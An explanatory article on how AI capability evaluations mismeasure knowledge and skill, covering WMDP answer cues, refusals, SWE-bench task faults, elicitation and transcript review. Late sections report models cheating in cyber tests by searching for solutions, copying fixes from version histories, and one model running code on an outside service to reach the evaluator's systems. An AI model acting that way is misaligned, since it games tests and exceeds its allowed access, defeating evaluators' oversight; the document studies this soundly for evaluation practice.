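Suppose a model has the knowledge to answer 80 of 100 questions and would guess 5 of the others correctly. It refuses 20 of the questions, answers 10 in a format the software can't read, and misreads another 10, on which it does no better than guessing. If these failures are unrelated to question difficulty, it gets 51 of the remaining 60 right, plus two or three of those it misread, for a score of about 54%. A model with the knowledge to answer only 39% of the questions would get the same score by guessing the rest.

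Cues in the options cause the opposite error. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest at random would score 55%. If it instead chose the longest option whenever it didn't know, and that was also right 46% of the time on those questions, it would score about 68%.

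### Answering from the options alone

O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of a body of text and trained language models from scratch on the rest. To find out whether the filtering had kept the models from learning about these threats, they needed a version of WMDP that a model couldn't pass by exploiting cues.

Three existing models, shown the options without the questions, chose the right option 55%, 51% and 50% of the time. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, probably had not memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ends three months before WMDP came out. All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 179, so they were probably responding to many of the same features of the options.

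Removing the 405 questions left a "robust" set of 868. The three models still answered between 27% and 34% of these correctly, which is close to chance, although the selection method guaranteed some of this drop.

The researchers also made a completion version with 1,076 questions, leaving out those that make sense only with the options in view, such as "which of the following is the most...". The software never shows the model the options together. It attaches each one to the question in turn, calculates the probability the model assigns to that text, adjusts for length, and picks the most probable option. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

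| Model | All questions | 405 flagged questions | 868 robust questions | Completion version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.9 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 38.1 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

These drops don't measure the effect of cues alone. A model can sometimes pick the right option without the question because only one option is a true statement about biology, and recognising that takes knowledge. Filtering the training data lowered scores on the flagged questions by 17 to 24 points, depending on the filter, and on the robust questions by about 9. It should have had little effect on the flagged questions if they required no biology. Some of them are therefore probably just easy biology, though a model may also need some familiarity with the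 subject to exploit the cues.

The completion version has its own auxiliary demand, because the probability a model assigns to an answer depends on how naturally the wording follows the question as well as on whether the answer is true. A correct but awkwardly worded answer can therefore get a lower probability than a wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B scores about 3 points higher than Tulu-3 8B on the full test but about 3.5 points lower on the completion version.

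### Checking that a low score means ignorance

A filtered model might also score low because the filter removed practice with multiple-choice questions along with the biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 additional multiple-choice examples from other subjects. Both gained about 2 points on the robust questions, and the gap of nearly 10 points between them remained.

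Another of their experiments separates reading from knowledge more directly. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract, so they could evidently read the questions, and their poor results without it are good evidence of missing knowledge. The experiment checks only simple reading, because they told Claude to write questions that would be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract.

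By contrast, models protected by *circuit breaking*, which trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing, did badly even when given the answer. Their low scores were therefore not evidence that they lacked the knowledge. Further training on general Wikipedia articles quickly undid the protection, while the filtered models' scores stayed low. This suggests that the circuit-broken models had kept much of their specialised biology knowledge all along, since such articles could hardly have taught them so much of it.

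### Refusals and unreadable answers

Refusal can hide knowledge in the same way. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) uses likelihood scoring partly because the software can compare the probabilities of the four answer letters even when a model's most probable reply is a refusal.

Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters scored from about 55% to 85% on WMDP's biology questions, and removing their safeguards barely changed their scores. In a separate test of willingness, which used openly harmful requests, removing the safeguards raised compliance with the biology requests from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. An evaluator who mistook the original refusals for ignorance would have badly underestimated what these models knew.

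Dombrowski and colleagues multiply accuracy by compliance to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities". For a model with 85% accuracy, this estimate rises from 4% to 81% when compliance rises from 5% to 95%. But a model that guesses at random and complies 95% of the time still scores 24%, because the measure includes lucky guesses. Correcting accuracy for guessing before multiplying would reduce that score to zero. The measure also assumes that a model answers the harmful requests as accurately as WMDP's more innocent questions.

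However, likelihood scoring is the same probability scoring that Hua and colleagues found unreliable, and it doesn't let a model reason before answering.

The alternative is to let the model write out its answer and then find its choice in the text. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes such a test, with up to 65,536 tokens per answer. Two of the four models, Llama 4 Maverick and Meta's own Code World Model, occasionally gave badly formatted choices. Meta treated this as an artefact of the test and had a language model extract the answers before scoring. Only gpt-oss-120b refused any WMDP questions in biology or chemistry. It refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, so refusals could have lowered its score by at most 1.7 percentage points on either test.

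Sometimes the evaluator's instructions cause the bad formatting. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the company's first open-weight model, the testing software for three biology tests asked for answers in the form "ANSWER: $LETTERS". Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software recorded their clear choices as missing. Reflection AI removed the dollar sign before scoring, since a model could otherwise have lost marks on a pathogen test for following the template too literally.

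These three tests also make guessing less effective. Each question has between four and ten statements, and a model gets the mark only if it selects every correct statement and no others. With six statements, a model that accepts or rejects each one at random has a 1.6% chance of success. But a model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently, gets only 53% of these questions right. A model can also lose the mark by misreading one statement, even if it knows the rest.

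Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers on these tests but reported them separately on World-Class Biology, where models write free answers. Beam refused 4.9% of the time on that test. It scored 37.9% with refusals included and 39.8% with them left out, and leaving them out moved it from eighth to sixth among 13 models. Excluding refusals isn't necessarily fairer, because models that refuse different questions are then scored on different questions.

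### Removing the options

Open-ended questions avoid cues in the answer options, but they also change what the test requires. Gringras gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Most of the items measure safety behaviour, such as avoiding stereotypes or flattery, rather than hazardous knowledge.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended (%) |
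|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Does not just agree with the user | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| BBQ | Does not rely on stereotypes | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Does not repeat common falsehoods | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| MMLU | Knows academic subjects | 85.4 | 76.2 |

In the sycophancy result, removing the answer options changes which model scores higher. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.1% with options, but without them GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.0%. However, software extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of any gap between the formats may come from the marking.

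MMLU, which Gringras included for comparison, is the closest of the four to WMDP. Its scores fell by 9.2 points without the options, as we would expect if recognising an answer is easier than producing one. But some questions made no sense without their options, and leaving out three that referred to them reduced the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points when the models answered directly. The remaining gap is a poor guide to WMDP because it comes from only 47 questions on ordinary subjects.

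### Revising questions and marking guidance together

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, relies more on open-ended questions than on multiple choice. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that open-ended questions are closer to how people use chatbots, and that a model can't answer them by ruling out wrong options. The answers are usually 100 to 400 words long, and a language model marks them using guidance written by experts.

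An open-ended question can be unfair in a way that a multiple-choice one can't, because the model may not realise how much the marker wants. If the marking guidance requires two items from a list of five, the question has to ask for two. If the question asks only for a name, the guidance shouldn't contain background facts that might lead the marker to penalise a bare name. The institute therefore revises the question and its guidance together. People or AI systems answer the draft questions, and staff review the answers and rewrite whatever caused problems, usually over two or three rounds. If an answer is hard to mark, they take that as a sign that the guidance needs work.

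This removes much of the unintended comprehension demand before the test begins, which is easier than estimating its effect afterwards. It works less well if the trial answers come from models unlike the ones that later take the test. As a partial safeguard for the marking, experts typically mark 50 of a new model's answers on each question set, and the institute's staff compare these marks with the automated ones.

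The institute also calculates the share of correct answers twice, once over all questions and once over those the model attempted. Its sample instructions give refusals a separate grade, "N", which includes replies that reluctantly offer a safer alternative. But "N" also covers refusals to answer "for lack of knowledge", so a model that says it doesn't know the answer can get the same grade as one that declines to share it. Only the first response is evidence of ignorance, so separate grades would make the results clearer.

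### What developers say the scores support

Developers now state the limits of these scores. Reflection AI used likelihood scoring on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions. Beam scored 62.4%, and the models in the comparison ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. According to the company, higher accuracy indicates that a model can recover more of the tested knowledge, but not that it would give dangerous help in a conversation or could combine its knowledge in a task with many steps.

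Beam's biology results illustrate the second limit. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of 13 models and well above the 31% reference score for human experts. But when ten people without scientific training spent five hours using a pre-launch version of Beam to plan a laboratory procedure, nine of the plans scored zero. The trial was small and covered only one task, but its result fits the company's warning that answering questions differs from helping someone carry out the work.

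Reflection AI warns mostly against reading too much into a high score, but its own conclusion rests partly on a fairly low one. It describes Beam's ability on WMDP as limited and its chemical knowledge as comparable to that of other open-weight models, and it rates the added risk of chemical weapons as "Limited", its term for no material change. Beam scored 16 points below the best model, and chance does not explain that gap, because sampling error on 408 questions is only about 5 points either way. The scoring method might explain it. Reflection AI built Beam to reason before answering, and likelihood scoring did not let it. If the other models lost equally from this, the comparison still holds, but if Beam lost more, it knows more chemistry than its score suggests. Parsing the models' written answers to the same 408 questions would show which is true.

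## Coding and cyber tasks set by written instructions

Evaluators test whether a model can carry out tasks, not just answer questions like WMDP's, by using *agents*, models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line. If an agent's written instructions leave out something the marking scheme requires, it can do competent work and still fail.

### Bug reports with missing information

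SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether agents can fix real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the project's code and the *issue*, the text in which someone reported the problem. It doesn't see the tests used to grade its work. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that the rest of the software still works.

The tests can require things that the issue never mentions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue about a setting that a software library ignored. The person who reported it wasn't sure whether this was a bug. To pass, an agent had to make the software display, word for word, a warning that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

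OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them reported a serious fault. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for leaving out necessary information and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. 68.3% of the tasks failed the screening, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

Discarding a task when even one developer flags it inflates these percentages. If each developer had flagged a random 15% of the issues, 39% would have had at least one flag. OpenAI acknowledges that the screening probably removed some good tasks.

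At least four-fifths of the tasks with missing information also had the other fault. The percentages for the two faults add up to 99.4, but only 68.3% of the tasks failed, so at least 31.1% of all tasks had both. This overlap matters because a vague issue does less harm when the tests accept any reasonable solution.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Part of the rise could come from an easier mix of tasks, since the share that would take a developer more than an hour fell from about 22% to 9%. But scores also rose among tasks with similar time estimates, which suggests the screening removed unfair tasks as well as long ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the unclear tasks may also have required more skill than clear ones with the same time estimate.

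Some of the discarded tasks were solvable. If GPT-4o had failed all of them, it would have needed a score of about 50% on the remaining tasks to reach 16% overall. It scored 33.2% on those tasks, which implies that it solved roughly 8% of the discarded ones. Either some of the discarded tasks were sound, or GPT-4o guessed or remembered information missing from the issue.

### Why OpenAI abandoned the benchmark and its replacement

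OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that used another name would fail.

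The audit covered only tasks that o3 found difficult, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks it represents are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were impossible to solve from their descriptions, no model could score above 83.6% without inside knowledge.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Memorisation helps most when the description leaves out a requirement, because careful reading cannot supply it.

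OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, while engineers in a separate review judged 34.1% broken. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that ambiguity or narrow tests made 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

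The best score on SWE-bench Pro had nevertheless reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, so models must have passed many of the broken ones. Some of these had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, but the engineers considered this the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may have passed some of the others by copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

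### Unclear instructions and hard ones

The reviewers of SWE-bench Pro had to distinguish missing information from ambiguity that a programmer could resolve by studying the surrounding code. A hard instruction provides everything the agent needs, but it may use difficult language or spread the information over many files, so a better reader will do better on it. An unclear instruction omits something the agent can't find or reasonably infer, so better reading doesn't help.

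An evaluator could tell a hard instruction from an unclear one by giving several experienced programmers exactly what the agent gets. If the instruction is hard, some programmers will fail, but any working solution will pass the tests. If it is unclear, they will produce different working solutions, and only some will pass.

Outside a test, a programmer can ask a project's developers what an unclear issue means, but SWE-bench gives the agent nobody to ask. OpenAI points out that people wrote these issues for human collaboration, often with long discussions. Noticing missing information and asking for it is part of a software engineer's work, so if that work is the target skill, the test should allow questions. If the test is only meant to show that a model can write code to a specification, the evaluator should supply the missing information.

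The same tasks could support both claims. Suppose a model solves 70% of them with complete descriptions, 40% with incomplete ones, and 60% with incomplete ones when it can question a simulated colleague who knows the missing requirements. Leaving out the information lowers its score by 30 percentage points, and letting it ask questions restores 20 of them. Evaluators should also make the colleague available on tasks with complete descriptions, to check whether the model asks needless questions.

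Instructions to a simulated user must also be clear. In τ-Bench Airline, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found faults in 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks. In eight of them, ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer could send the conversation off course even if the agent understood everything. The others had inconsistent policies, database errors or marking errors.

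Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, on average across 13 models. The researchers first looked at tasks that nearly every agent failed, and dropping such tasks raises the average even if the tasks are fair. Their manual check of each task before excluding it is better evidence that the tasks were faulty.

### Sorting failures by reading transcripts

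A *transcript* records an agent's instructions, its actions, the results and any visible reasoning. It can help an evaluator decide why a run failed:

| Cause | Typical signs in the transcript | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Misread task | Competent work towards the wrong goal | Restate the instruction |
| Broken environment | Errors from tools that the agent used correctly | Repair the tools |
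| Refusal | The agent declines, or stops without explanation | Test a version without safeguards |
| Lack of skill | The right goal and working tools, but no solution | Allow more time or better tools |

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that agent tests rely on a lot of software, which creates many opportunities for bugs. But an error message doesn't prove that a bug caused the agent to fail. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses a language model to grade access to tools from 0 to 3. A grade of 2 means the agent worked around a problem, and 3 means the problem led it to fail.

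The causes can overlap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that an agent's *scaffold*, the software that supplies its tools and standing instructions, sometimes contradicts the benchmark's instructions. An agent that follows the scaffold's instructions has in a sense misread the task, but the test is at fault.

Lack of skill is the hardest cause to establish, because an evaluator first has to rule out the other three. Rerunning the task with a clearer instruction provides better evidence than the transcript alone. If the agent succeeds in 1 of 10 runs with the original instruction and 8 of 10 with the clearer one, it probably misread the original, unless the new wording gave away part of the solution. If it still fails, misreading is a less likely explanation.

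Evaluators should read successful transcripts as carefully as failed ones. If they read only the failures, they will correct the errors that lowered the score and miss those that raised it.

### The UK institute's elicitation protocol

Tests of dangerous capabilities usually aim to measure a model's best performance, since a determined attacker would try different prompts and tools. Finding that best performance is called elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

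The protocol is a checklist. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments that includes the UK, adds details on how to divide the test items. Together they suggest this procedure:

1. Choose a baseline to compare against and decide how to analyse the results.
2. Divide the items into three separate sets: two to five for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test.
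3. Run a pilot on the exploratory items and read what the model does.
4. Use the tuning items to improve the prompts, tools and settings. Fix egregious failures, and record every change, the reason for it and its effect.
5. Run the chosen setup on the final items, which nobody has looked at during tuning.
6. Report what failed to help as well as what helped.

Clarifying the instructions is part of the fourth step. Refusals need separate treatment, so AISI, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, asks developers for access to a version of the model without the usual safety training.

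### The best of ten prompts

The final test needs fresh items because the highest score during tuning is partly luck. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 3 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so it overstates the model's performance by

$$1.54 \times 3 \approx 4.6 \text{ points}.$$

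With two prompts the overstatement would be 1.7 points, and with 100 it would be 7.5.

Real prompts differ in quality, as the experiments with punctuation and spacing showed. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the prompts' true scores and $\sigma$ the standard error of each measurement. If both are normally distributed, the best-scoring of ten prompts will appear to beat the average prompt by

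$$1.54\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

and the fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that advantage will be real. If $\tau$ is 4 points and $\sigma$ is 3, the apparent advantage is 7.7 points, of which 4.9 are real and 2.8 are luck. Fresh items remove the 2.8 points on average and keep the 4.9.

Testing all ten prompts on the same items reduces the overstatement. An easy set of items raises every prompt's score, so it doesn't affect which prompt scores highest. If the errors in the ten equally good prompts' scores had a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement would fall from 4.6 points to 2.3.

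Holding items back also makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator reserves 25 of 100 cyber tasks for the final test and the model solves half of them, the standard error is about 10 points, compared with 5 points if all 100 tasks were used. The evaluator could instead choose a prompt on each half of the tasks, score it on the other half, and average the two results. Every task then contributes to the final score, but the two halves may favour different prompts, so the average measures the method of choosing a prompt rather than any single prompt.

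An attacker who can easily tell when an attempt has worked can try all ten prompts on the same target. The share of tasks that at least one prompt solves is then a fair measure of what the attacker could achieve, as long as the test allows no more attempts than the attacker would have.

### Success without the intended skill

An agent can also complete a task without using the skill the test is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. In AISI's cyber evaluations, a model has to find a piece of text hidden in a simulated system. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution.

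AISI used a language model to detect these attempts and says its figures are minimum estimates because the detector may miss some. Staff also review transcripts by hand, and as far as they know, no undetected cheating has inflated AISI's published results.

Some cheating may come from misreading the rules. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and often described them as allowed. AISI thinks this could reflect genuine misunderstanding. Evaluators could test this by stating the disputed rule more plainly and rerunning the task.

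A faulty task can also encourage cheating. AISI once misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. This run would have counted as an ordinary failure in the pass rate.

A model that cheats on a task may still have the skill being tested, so it is unclear how to score those runs. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, for a raw score of 60%, but cheats in 15 of the 60. Counting the 15 as failures gives 45%, and excluding them gives 45 of 85, or 53%. To find out whether the model could have succeeded honestly, the evaluator has to remove the shortcut and run those tasks again.

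### When a model wins every time

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest simulated company network to date, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

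EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, while an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. Excluding that run is reasonable because the model didn't cause the problem. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 74% to 100%.

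A model that scores 100% understood the task well enough to complete it, and clearer instructions cannot raise its score. But they could help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero. If it succeeded after the institute clarified the goal without giving technical help, then misunderstanding was part of the reason it had failed. Clearer rules could also show whether a successful model breaks the rules because it misunderstands them.

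Less detailed instructions would reveal more about the two Astra models' abilities. When the concern is an inexperienced attacker, AISI recommends prompts that reflect that inexperience. Evaluators could gradually remove expert detail from the instructions and see when the success rate starts to fall. If it stayed near 100% with a short request from a novice, the model would need very little expertise from its user. Speed can also separate models that always succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra took about five hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), and an equally successful model that took longer might be spending some of that time working out what the instructions meant.
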